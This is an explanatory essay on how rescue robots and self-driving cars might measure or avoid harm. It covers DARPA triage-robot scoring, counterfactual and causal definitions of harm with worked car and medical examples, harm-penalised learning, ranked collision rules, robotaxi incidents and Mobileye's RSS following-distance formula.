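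| Injuries to head, torso, arms and legs | Normal, wound or (for limbs) amputation | 1 each | −1 each |
| Alertness of eyes, speech and movement | Such as open or closed, normal or absent | 2 each | −2 each |

Locating the casualty accurately earned another 5 points. Speed earned bonuses, including some for reporting within a "golden window", the period when treatment is likely to prevent death. Blood pressure is not on the list, so even a perfect report would lack one of the inputs to TRISS, the formula hospitals use to estimate a patient's chance of survival.

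The scoring system encouraged guessing. If a blank answer scores nothing, reporting on severe bleeding raises the expected score whenever the answer has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, and tossing a coin gains one point on average. Missing a severe bleed also carried the same penalty as reporting one that was not there, although a missed bleed could kill a real patient.

### How accurate the robots were

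DART, a team from the research organisation Battelle, won in 2024 with 92.5 points, followed by Coordinated Robotics with 84 and the University of Maryland's RoboScout with 73. DART won again in 2025 with 728 points, ahead of RoboScout with 630 and Coordinated Robotics with 546. The scoring had changed, so the two years' totals can't be compared. DART's lead in 2025 came from the airplane crash. In the night ambush it finished fourth, with 192 points to Coordinated Robotics' 279.

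Point totals are a poor measure of how often a robot was right. The most detailed accuracy figures come from Chiron, Carnegie Mellon University's team, which finished fourth out of 11 in 2024. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of 20 casualties Chiron assessed correctly on each of nine signs.

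| Sign | Detectors alone | With Bayesian network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe bleeding | 6 | 12 |
| Respiratory distress | 5 | 16 |
| Head injury | 0 | 15 |
| Torso injury | 0 | 11 |
| Leg injury | 8 | 11 |
| Arm injury | 3 | 8 |
| Eyes | 0 | 8 |
| Movement | 0 | 8 |
| Speech | 3 | 7 |
| All signs, out of 180 | 25 (14%) | 96 (53%) |

The first column shows what the robots' separate detectors got right. Most of the shortfall came from missing answers, because the detectors gave a result in only 55 of the 180 cases. A Bayesian network then filled the gaps. It links the signs by conditional probabilities, so evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. For example, a lost leg makes severe bleeding very likely, and a head wound gives a 70% chance that the eyes are closed. The team had no suitable records of mass-casualty incidents, so three emergency specialists described the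 links in words and the engineers turned the words into probabilities, such as 0.8 to 0.95 for "almost always".

The improvement is large, but much of it came from inference rather than better observation. The detectors never produced an answer about a head or torso injury, so all 26 correct answers on those two signs were inferred from other signs and from the experts' general expectations. Such guesses are useful to a medic who would otherwise have nothing. They are least reliable for unusual casualties, some of whom will be among the most urgent. The detectors also have trouble with rare cases. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, an engineer named Gaus says that robots will miss a kind of casualty that was absent from their training data, such as someone half-buried or missing a limb.

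Severe bleeding is the most important sign here, since it can kill quickly and a medic can often stop it. With the network's help, Chiron gave 19 answers and got 12 right. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 12 right about 18% of the time. The best teams may not have done much better, at least on the first two courses of 2024, where DART beat Chiron by only eight points each time. On the third, the gap was 78 points after Chiron had a hardware failure.

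DARPA also ran a separate competition, without robots, that came closer to forecasting. Teams used data from real trauma patients to predict which life-saving interventions each patient would need within a set period. In 2025 the leading team, MSAI, scored 25.87 with extensive health records and 25.53 with vital signs alone. If that result carries over to a disaster site, a robot that could measure vital signs well might predict these needs almost as well without a person's medical history. But vital signs are hard to measure well when the person is lying in smoke or under rubble.

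The 2026 final at Disaster City in Texas tested the robots first on their own and then alongside medics. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition* page, half of the joint score depended on how quickly and accurately the robots located and classified casualties. Another 20% depended on how many of the severely injured the medics treated before they "expired", and the remaining 30% on evacuating the right people first. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) reports that RoboScout won the $1.5 million prize with its own drones and three four-legged Spot robots. The scenario was an open-air market just after a tornado, with 54 casualties, some trapped in basements and others walking around asking for help.

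### Urgency in place of survival

None of the scoring rules from 2024 to 2026 included an estimate of a person's chance of survival. The robots reported signs and, in the final, an evacuation priority. PRONTO's display for medics marks each casualty on a map in a colour that shows severity. Chiron's network calculates the probability that a person has a condition now, such as severe bleeding, not the probability that the person will live.

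DARPA could hardly have scored survival probabilities in these exercises. Judges can check a report of severe bleeding against the injury they assigned to a volunteer, but the volunteer isn't really hurt, so there is no survival outcome to check. To test a robot's estimate of a 45% chance of survival, they would need the outcomes of many real patients.

Urgency is also a better guide than survival probability alone to how much difference help would make, which is what a rescuer needs to know. Two people could each have an 11% chance of survival, even though a tourniquet would save one and nothing would save the other. The golden-window bonus rewarded reports that came while treatment could still help.

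The disadvantage of categories is that they produce ties. With 54 casualties and a handful of priority levels, many people will share a level. Medics can cope with that because they can look for themselves or start with whoever is nearest. A robot that also carried out the rescue would sometimes face two equally urgent people. In that situation, A saved neither robot in 14 of 33 runs. The rescue robot would need a rule for choosing one person, even if the rule was a coin toss, and it would have to remember the result.

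## The car that hit the fence: what counts as harm

In Winfield and colleagues' simplest case, the robot's best action was to bump into a person to keep them out of a hole. The robot could choose that action using only its danger scores, but we can't tell from those scores whether it harmed the person or helped them. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) raise the same question about a self-driving car in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*.

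The car is on a highway when it detects a stationary vehicle ahead, which it will hit within 8 seconds. The manufacturer's standard gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over after an alert, so he would not have enough time. The car therefore steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and the impact injures him. If it had carried on, both he and the other driver would have suffered much worse injuries. Bob says that the car harmed him, and that if it had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming traffic, passed the stationary vehicle and returned to his own lane unhurt.

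### Worse off than otherwise

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an event harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Whether the car harmed Bob then depends on what it would have done instead. Steering into the fence benefited him if the car would otherwise have carried on into the stationary vehicle, but harmed him if the car would otherwise have alerted him and he is as good a driver as he thinks.

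It is odd to call a crash into a fence a benefit. The philosopher Carlson imagines someone who punches him but would otherwise have hit him with a baseball bat. On the counterfactual account, the punch benefits him, a conclusion he says many would find "plainly false".

In cases like this, which philosophers call preemption, one cause acts before another that would have done at least as much damage. In an example from Ben Bradley, which Beckers and colleagues discuss, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the counterfactual account the heart attack did him no harm.

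The account can also imply harm where there seems to be none. In another of Bradley's examples, which *Harm* quotes, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him, although most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

One possible repair is to call an act harmful whenever any available alternative would have been better for the person, but this definition is too broad. It counts the punch as harmful, since the attacker could have hit nobody, but it also implies that anyone who keeps a set of golf clubs harms everyone who would have liked to have them.

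### Causing a bad condition

On causal accounts, an event harms someone if it causes a condition that is bad for them. In the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's version, these conditions include pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death. By that test, the car harmed Bob and the heart attack harmed Batman. But Richens and colleagues point out that someone who steals half of a lottery winner's prize harms the winner, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad condition. These accounts also tend to leave "cause" undefined, which doesn't help a programmer.

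In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh distinguishes harm from harming. People suffer harm when they lose well-being or are in a state of ill-being. Bob has suffered harm in this sense, since he was uninjured a moment earlier. He and the manufacturer disagree about a separate question, whether the car harmed him.

Bradley concluded that the concept of harm was a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it. A planner could take his advice by working with injuries and their probabilities, without classifying anything as harm. Beckers and colleagues still want a definition, partly because regulators use the word. A machine has no informal understanding of "harm" to rely on, and the proposal for the EU's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

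Philosophers still disagree about what counts as harm. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* defends a rival to both the counterfactual and the causal accounts. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* criticizes a proposal to compare the person's situation with how things would have gone if the agent had done nothing. It argues that this comparison fails when an agent performs several actions at once, as a car may in an emergency by steering, braking and sounding its horn.

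### Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's conditions

Beckers and colleagues describe a situation with a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. X is the action, O is the outcome for the person, and u(O) is that outcome's utility, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). They add a default utility d, which is roughly how well off the person could reasonably expect to be. An action x that led to outcome o harmed the person if two conditions hold:

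- H1: u(o) < d. The person ended up worse off than the default.
- H2: there is an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′, with u(o) < u(o′), such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

The action strictly harmed the person if a further condition holds for the same alternative:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would really have produced.

The outcomes o′ and o″ can differ because of how Beckers and colleagues define "caused". On the usual "but-for" test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. Their definition, from Halpern's earlier work, also lets the analyst hold some other facts as they actually were while changing the action. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If the analyst holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and removes the heart attack, he lives. So the heart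 attack caused his death and harmed him.

Given the default utility d, Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Robin had no reason to expect them, so d is his utility without them and H1 fails. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs every season, d would be higher and Batman would have harmed him. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, but not a waiter in a country where nobody expects one.

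Beckers and colleagues don't say how to set the default, d. They see this as a strength, because two people may disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient because they assume different defaults. Leaving d open also means that whoever sets it can often determine whether something counts as harm.

### Working through Bob's case

Let the outcome be 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary vehicle, and let each outcome's utility equal its value. (This reverses the harm scores in planning software, where 1 is the worst.) The default is that Bob is unhurt, so d = 1. Suppose the manufacturer gave the car only two options, to steer into the fence or do nothing.

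H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 also holds. Bob did not in fact hit the stationary vehicle, and if we hold that fixed but remove the steering, he hits nothing and the outcome is 1. Steering into the fence rather than doing nothing therefore caused an outcome of 0.5 rather than 1, so the car harmed Bob. But H3 fails because doing nothing would really have led to an outcome of 0. The car therefore did not strictly harm Bob, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

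Holding the second collision fixed is hard to accept here, because the car steered away to prevent that collision. Beckers and colleagues cite Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, who deny that an almost identical case involves any harm.

If the car has a third option, alerting Bob, and he is right about his driving, then an alert would have led to an outcome of 1. H3 therefore holds for that alternative, and the car strictly harmed him.

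| Options in the model | Outcome of the alternative | Harm | Strict harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fence or do nothing | 0 (do nothing) | Yes | No |
| Alert added, Bob right about his skill | 1 (alert) | Yes | Yes |
| Alert added, Bob wrong about his skill | 0 (alert) | Yes | No |

Beckers and colleagues' model shows that the disagreement is about whether an alert belongs on the list of options and how Bob would have responded to one. They do not try to say who is right. At best, the car could have had an estimate of the probability that a driver like Bob would get past the stationary vehicle. With these utilities, an alert is the better choice if that probability is above 50%.

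Neither side mentions braking, and the example is a dilemma only if braking is left out. At 120 km/h, a vehicle 8 seconds ahead is about 270 metres away, and a car braking hard on a dry road can stop in about 80 metres. If braking is one of the available actions and would have worked, hitting the fence strictly harmed Bob, however badly he drives.

The available options matter in rescues too. Beckers and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin in which Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river and breaks her arm. If Veronica's only alternative was to leave Betty in the river, the rescue did not harm her. If Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking the arm, the answer depends on whether the default for a drowning person is to be rescued uninjured or not to be rescued.

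The philosopher Alastair Norcross holds that an act is harmful only relative to some chosen alternative. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him, but Bob's case seems to favour Norcross, because the car left Bob better off than if it had done nothing and worse off than if it had braked.

### A default action instead of a default utility

Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual account but make the comparison explicit. Whoever asks about harm must name a default action, and the harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under it:

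harm = max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action))

When the outcome of the default action is uncertain, they average over what might have happened, given everything known about what did happen.

For Bob, the harm is 0 if the default is to carry on, and 0.5 if the default is to alert him and he is right about his skill. The harm is also 0 if the default is the manufacturer's own policy of steering into the fence, because the action is then compared with itself, so a manufacturer would prefer that default.

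To handle preemption, Richens and colleagues compare two cases with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals a dollar from a man, which stops Eve from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots a captive whom Eve is about to torture to death. They consider the theft harmful but the shot, intuitively, not harmful. They therefore add a distinction between direct harm, which ignores the action's effect on what Eve does, and total harm, which includes it. The theft did direct harm, but they consider total harm more relevant to the shot, because Alice fired to prevent the torture. By that reasoning, hitting the fence resembles the shot, and the car did Bob no harm that matters morally.

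Beckers and colleagues object that comparing against a default action can hide real harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug, following clinical guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, and that someone asking whether the drug was harmful would compare it with no treatment.

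They also offer their own counterexamples. In one, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. The officer can't save him, because one enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. But since the first sniper doesn't actually fire, an analyst can hold that fact fixed, imagine the rescue, and find that the soldier lives. Beckers and colleagues' definition therefore implies that the officer harmed him. This is the wrong answer, although the same method of holding facts fixed gives the right one about Batman's heart attack.

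Another counterexample concerns the default utility. Alice steals money from a man, and a colleague gives him the same amount. Because he is back at his default, H1 fails, and the definition implies that the theft did no harm. These objections are serious, but Richens and colleagues can avoid similar trouble only by choosing the default action and the type of harm to suit each case.

### Measuring the amount

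Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turned their yes-or-no definition into a quantity. The amount of harm in a single case is

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

with o′ chosen to give the largest value among the outcomes that pass the causal test.

They apply it to a medical example from Richens and colleagues. Half the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% either way, but Richens and colleagues say doctors prefer treatment 1.

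| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients it harms, by Richens and colleagues' definition | 0% | 10% |
| Patients it harms, by Beckers and colleagues' definition | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have recovered without it, whereas half of the people treatment 2 kills would have lived if left untreated. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative. If the two treatments' effects are independent, four-fifths of the 20% who die after treatment 1 would have lived with treatment 2, or 16% of all patients. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that turned everyone away would harm nobody. Richens and colleagues answer that in medicine a drug's harms are normally measured against a placebo,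 and a drug that is worse than another is called less effective, not harmful.

With only two options, the formula gives Bob the same harm score whether the car steers into the fence or does nothing. Steering into the fence scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Doing nothing scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because the best the fence could have given him was 0.5 and he gets 0. A car that minimised only Bob's score would therefore treat the fence and the much worse crash as equal. Condition H3 would break the tie by setting the fence's score to 0, but Beckers and colleagues leave H3 out of the quantitative paper because they think it rarely matters. Counting the harm to the other driver would also break the tie. Comparing Bob's utilities directly, 0.5 for the fence and 0 for doing nothing, favours the fence without either addition.

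Beckers and colleagues also discuss how fast a driverless car should go. They suppose that a trip at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, that driving at 80% of the limit halves the risk, and that buyers still prefer the faster car. Minimising expected harm favours the slower one. To match the buyers' preference, Beckers and colleagues use a weighting function that treats the tiny probability as zero. This may describe how people think about familiar risks, but it is a poor guide for a manufacturer, because over ten million trips it would leave out five extra deaths on average.

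### What survival rates leave open

Suppose that in one kind of emergency, exactly 60% of people survive if the car does A and exactly 50% survive if it does B. Let h be the share of all people who would die under A but live under B. It can be as low as zero, and it cannot be more than 40% because only 40% die under A. Richens and colleagues give the general upper limit as the smaller of the share who survive under B and the share who die under A. The table shows three possibilities for 100 people.

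| | Least harm | A and B independent | Most harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live either way | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Live only under A | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Live only under B | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Die either way | 40 | 20 | 0 |

Every column gives 60 survivors under A and 50 under B. A trial that assigned people to A or B at random would produce the same results in all three cases, since nobody can undergo both. Extra assumptions can narrow the range; for example, if A is never worse than B for anyone, h is zero. Richens and colleagues mention that engineers can measure the counterfactual directly in a simulation by rerunning the same case with a different action, but the result is then a fact about the simulated people.

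If all that matters is the number of survivors, A is better by 10 in every column and h is irrelevant. Statisticians and computer scientists have been arguing about this in medicine. Beckers and colleagues report that Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule, which is to treat whenever treatment improves the average outcome. Mueller and Pearl would give extra weight to patients whom the treatment kills and who would otherwise have lived. With B as the default, and λ as the extra weight on harm, their approach favours A only if

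10 > λ × h

where h is a percentage. If harm counts double (λ = 1), A is the right choice when h is below 10 and the wrong one when it is above. A robot with perfect survival probabilities, better than anything the robot in *I, Robot* could have had, still would not know which side of that line it was on.

### Learning systems that limit harm

Most machine learning systems learn from a reward that depends on the situation, the action and the outcome, but not on what would have happened otherwise. Richens and colleagues proved that such rewards can lead to needless harm whenever some outcome can matter to the person at least as much as the choice of action. For any such reward, there is some change in the environment after which a system that maximises it will choose a harmful action when another would have been at least as good overall and done less harm. This happens even if engineers retrain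 the system in the new environment.

Their remedy is to maximise utility minus weighted harm, U − λh. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they found a dose with 90% less expected harm than the most effective dose and 2% less benefit.

In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) extend the idea to a series of decisions. They define the harm rate as the probability that an action turns out worse for an individual than a reference action would have, and subtract a penalty for this rate from the reward. They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months.

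| Treatment policy | Average outcome (higher is better) | Harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The one in the records | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Learned, no harm penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Learned, penalty of 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Learned, penalty of 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |

The penalty cut harm by more than half and reduced the outcome by about 12%. But the harm rate depends on how each patient's outcomes under the two treatments are correlated, which no data can reveal, for the same reason that no trial can reveal h. Li and colleagues have to assume a correlation (zero, for the figures above) and recommend trying several. Across the correlations they tried, the harm rate at a penalty of 3 stayed between 0.122 and 0.130. This narrow range is only weak evidence that the assumption matters little, because they may have varied the correlation in training but not in scoring. Their formula for the harm rate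 depends on the correlation, yet the policy with no penalty has a harm rate of exactly 0.268 at every correlation.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a learned system takes harm into account. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proved that an observer cannot work out from a system's behaviour alone how much harm its internal model predicts its decisions will cause, because different internal models can produce the same behaviour. A regulator who wanted a car to respect a counterfactual definition of harm would therefore have to inspect the car's model as well as its driving, which is difficult if the car runs on a single end-to-end network.

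### What a car would need

To apply any of these formal definitions, a car would need a list of its options, a causal model of what each would lead to, a utility for every outcome and a default. The causal model is the most demanding, because it has to predict how particular people would have reacted to things that never happened. Computing time is a smaller worry. It can grow exponentially with the number of variables under Beckers and colleagues' definition, but they expect most models to be small. Richens and colleagues object that nobody can check every alternative when actions vary continuously, as steering does, but a planner that scores a fixed set of candidate paths would avoid that difficulty.

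The default is easier to set on the road than in a restaurant. Road users can reasonably expect to arrive uninjured, so d = 1 is hard to dispute, although a court might instead ask what a careful human driver would have achieved. If some path leaves everyone unhurt, it does no harm under any of the definitions, so the car can choose it without knowing which one is correct. The definitions differ when every path injures someone, or when something else would have injured the person anyway. Even then, comparing the likely injuries is usually enough to choose a path, as it is for the fence.

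A designer might want a car to be especially reluctant to injure people who would otherwise be safe, such as a pedestrian on the pavement beside a road where two cars are about to collide. The car would then also have to predict who those people are. A rule against leaving the road towards a pedestrian would achieve much the same thing without the prediction.

The definitions are better suited to judging the car afterwards, to decide whether the manufacturer owes Bob anything. An investigator can read the car's logs, find out whether the brakes worked and see from Bob's medical records how badly the fence hurt him. Bob's claim about his driving is harder to check, but the investigator could put a few hundred drivers in a simulator, give each an alert and 8 seconds, and count how many get past. That would not prove what Bob himself would have done. The manufacturer could have run the same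 test before it decided that drivers need 10 seconds.

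## Rules that replace harm with collisions and distances

To apply a formal definition of harm while driving, a car would have to predict injuries, including injuries in events that never happen. Gerdes and Thornton proposed an approach that doesn't use the concept of harm and only requires the car to identify what it might hit.

They reached this position by asking what a cost function for harm would require. Engineers could base estimates of property damage, injury and death on statistics from past crashes, but the car would have to match the people in front of it to people in the records. Matching them takes details such as the model of an approaching car, and recognition software sometimes gets even the basic type of object wrong. "With the objects themselves uncertain", they wrote, the value of highly detailed calculations "seems questionable".

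Suppose a car calculates an 80% chance that a shape ahead is a cyclist and a 20% chance that it is a road sign. If the collision would kill a cyclist 10% of the time, the chance that hitting the shape kills someone is 8%. A better injury model might correct the 10% to 12%, which would raise the chance of a death to 9.6%. Finding out what the shape is would change it more, to either 10% or zero. But this is an argument only against detailed estimates, since a car can treat hitting a person as worse than hitting a sign without any crash statistics.

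Gerdes and Thornton also disliked how such a car might behave with perfect information. If it minimised damage to everyone, it might sacrifice its owner, and it could penalise cyclists for wearing helmets. If it mainly protected its occupants, it would hit a pedestrian instead of another car, because that collision would do them less damage.

So they preferred a duty "to not initiate a collision rather than to prevent harm", instead of survival calculations like those in *I, Robot*. A car is most likely to injure someone by hitting them. If someone shut their hand in the car's door, that would remain their own responsibility, as it is today. The car also wouldn't have to drive into a crash between other people.

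They ranked three rules, in the style of Asimov's laws:

1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that collision would break rule 1.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that collision would break rule 1 or 2.

To follow these rules, the car has to sort objects into three categories, and an object in the wrong category gets the wrong priority. The ranking still contains an estimate of harm, since it puts people outside vehicles first as the most vulnerable. But engineers make that estimate once, for whole categories, before the car is on the road.

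### From ranked rules to steering

The planner normally follows its lane by minimising J, the cost of straying from the desired line and of moving the steering abruptly. The three rules are constraints on the paths it may consider. Gerdes and Thornton leave out the exact mathematics, but a simple version with slack variables would be:

minimise J + W₁s₁ + W₂s₂ + W₃s₃

Here s₁ is the number of metres by which a path runs into a pedestrian or cyclist, s₂ is the same for vehicles, and s₃ is the same for other objects. The weights W₁, W₂ and W₃ are very large, and W₁ is the largest. If a clear path exists, all three slack variables are zero and the planner chooses a path using J alone, so the car drives smoothly. If every path hits something, at least one slack variable is above zero, and the weights bias the planner towards hitting an object rather than a vehicle, and a vehicle rather than a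 person.

The weights have to be far apart to enforce the ranking. If W₁ were only twice W₂, the planner would run one metre into a pedestrian to avoid running three metres into a car. But weights that far apart can bring back the instability that constraints were meant to avoid. Engineers can prevent this by solving the problem in stages, first making s₁ as small as possible, then s₂, then s₃, though this takes more computation.

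Traffic laws can go into the same formula with much lower weights. Gerdes and Thornton considered a fourth rule, to obey traffic laws unless that conflicted with the other three, but they noticed that human drivers weigh many of these laws against other goals, as when they cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a straight two-lane road with a shoulder and an obstacle blocking its lane, using a type of algorithm that had already run on test vehicles.

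| Treatment of the lane's edges | What the car does |
| --- | --- |
| Strict constraints, or a very high cost to cross either edge | Brakes to a stop and stays there |
| Low cost to cross the centre line, as in a passing zone | Passes on the left if nothing is coming |
| High cost to cross the centre line, low cost to use the shoulder | Passes on the right, along the shoulder |

Stopping may be safest for the car, but the stopped car and the obstacle then form a bigger obstacle for everyone behind. The penalty for crossing the centre line should stay high where the car can't see far enough ahead to notice oncoming traffic in time. In all three simulations the car could avoid hitting anything, so they test the treatment of traffic law but not the ranking of collisions.

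### A low-speed and a high-speed collision

Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h on a two-lane road when a pedestrian steps out. The car can brake at 8 m/s², which would stop it in 30.9 metres, but the pedestrian is 12 centimetres closer than that when the brakes take hold. If the car brakes in a straight line, it will hit the pedestrian at 5 km/h. If it steers round the pedestrian without braking, it will hit an oncoming car head-on at 80 km/h.

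Under the ranking, the car should choose the head-on crash, because rule 1 takes priority over rule 2. Hitting the pedestrian would probably cause only a bruise, while the head-on crash could kill people in both cars. The car would have 256 times as much kinetic energy in the head-on crash as in the collision with the pedestrian.

With slack variables, the choice depends on the weights. Braking gives s₁ = 0.12, the distance by which the car overshoots. If swerving takes the car's path through the full 4.5-metre length of the oncoming car, s₂ = 4.5. The planner brakes if W₁ is less than about 37 times W₂ and swerves if it is more. An engineer who enforced the ranking loosely would get the better result here, because the overshoot happens to grow with the square of the impact speed.

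The ranking also fails in less dramatic cases. A car following it would hit a tree at speed to avoid scraping an empty parked car. The ranking also gives a motorcyclist the same priority as a lorry driver and provides no way to choose between two pedestrians.

Gerdes and Thornton knew that their rules would not always give the best outcome. In their example, the car causes major property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They argued that a well-designed car might avoid every physically avoidable collision, so such choices should be very rare. They thought society might accept "suboptimal outcomes" in those cases in return for the clarity and comfort of cars that plainly respect human life.

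That is a fair reply when only property would be damaged, but it is much less persuasive when the ranking makes two cars collide. Even if such a crash is rare, investigators would learn that the alternative was contact at 5 km/h. An engineer could easily add an exception for very slow contact, because the planner already predicts the car's speed along each path. Impact speed is a crude estimate of harm, but it would be enough to choose correctly here without knowing the pedestrian's age or chance of survival.

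### Harm without contact

A car that never moves obeys all three rules. Gerdes and Thornton deliberately dropped the part of Asimov's First Law that forbids letting people come to harm through inaction. In a footnote, they noted the risk that a car could avoid its own accident in a way that leaves other vehicles unable to avoid theirs, but they thought communication between vehicles and well-chosen constraints could prevent this. Robotaxis have since put people at risk by standing still.

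The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes an attack on a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers in San Francisco that January. A man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them. The car did not move because he was close to it. Waymo's support staff said they would not direct it away while someone stood nearby, and the software does not let passengers take over the driving. After about six minutes the man moved away and the car drove off.

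In May 2026 two men attacked a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, the car stopped after one of them grabbed its bumper, and remote staff refused Watson's request to move it while the men smashed its windows. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the attack lasted about ten minutes. KQED described a milder case from 2024, in which a man stood in front of a woman's Waymo at a red light, then came back with a second man to demand her phone number.

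Driving off is not always the safest response. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, whose Waymo was surrounded by five men on e-bikes in Los Angeles, said he had felt safe inside and that a human driver might have panicked and made things worse. To decide well, a car would have to judge whether the people outside were dangerous, how long the windows would hold and whether moving would injure anyone. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Gazetteer SF that he doubted remote staff could work out what was happening quickly enough to help.

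Gerdes and Thornton asked whether a self-driving car should hand control to a human driver when it predicts an imminent collision. All the self-driving cars they knew of had a "big red button" that returned control to a human driver. Fulop, by contrast, understood the danger better than the car did but had no way to act on it. If a passenger could ask the car to back away when the space behind is clear, the car could rely on the passenger's judgement of the threat and would only have to check for collisions.

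Blocked emergency vehicles are a more common problem. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance in March. A police officer spoke to the company through the car, which moved after at least a minute. The ambulance service said this had no significant effect on patient care. In a letter to developers that July, NHTSA (2026), the US vehicle safety regulator, described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars blocking ambulances and firefighters and driving into active emergency scenes.

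NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and denied that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases", so Gerdes and Thornton's appeal to rarity doesn't help here. Groups of cars can also get stuck at once. Barmann describes Waymos blocking San Francisco's streets during a power cut in December 2025 and again after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, when the mayor said they had brought traffic "to a standstill".

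A car can get out of an ambulance's way without calculating the patient's chance of survival. It needs to detect the cues on NHTSA's list (flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones) and then find somewhere to go. These cues are proxies for harm, as collisions are, but they are not easy to act on. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a moving police roadblock. Waymo then recalled its software because of how it handled closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic.

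Regulators have also chosen proxies. Texas now requires robotaxi companies to have licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). California will fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). A time limit is easy to enforce, but 30 minutes is far too long for patients whose chance of survival falls within minutes, such as drowning victims.

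### A following distance in place of harm

The best-known formal alternative to estimating harm is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye (*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, 2017). RSS is an attempt to express mathematically the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

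No car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aimed for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They wanted to prove that a car meets this standard because evidence from driving accumulates slowly. By their estimate, it would take about 30 billion miles to show that a car causes less than one death per billion hours, and any change to the software would restart the count. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are less than 1% of that distance.

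RSS has five rules. A car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must take care where visibility is poor, and must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum distance. The worst case is that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind goes on accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The distance that just prevents a collision is

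d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at B at most.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s².

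| Part of the formula | Calculation | Metres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rear car travels at its original speed before responding | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Extra distance from accelerating | ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 0.4 |
| Rear car brakes from 21.5 m/s | 21.5² / (2 × 4) | 57.8 |
| Front car brakes from 20 m/s | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 |
| Safe distance | | 43.2 |

This is close to the 40 metres that a human driver would leave under the "two-second rule", which Mobileye cites as the everyday equivalent.

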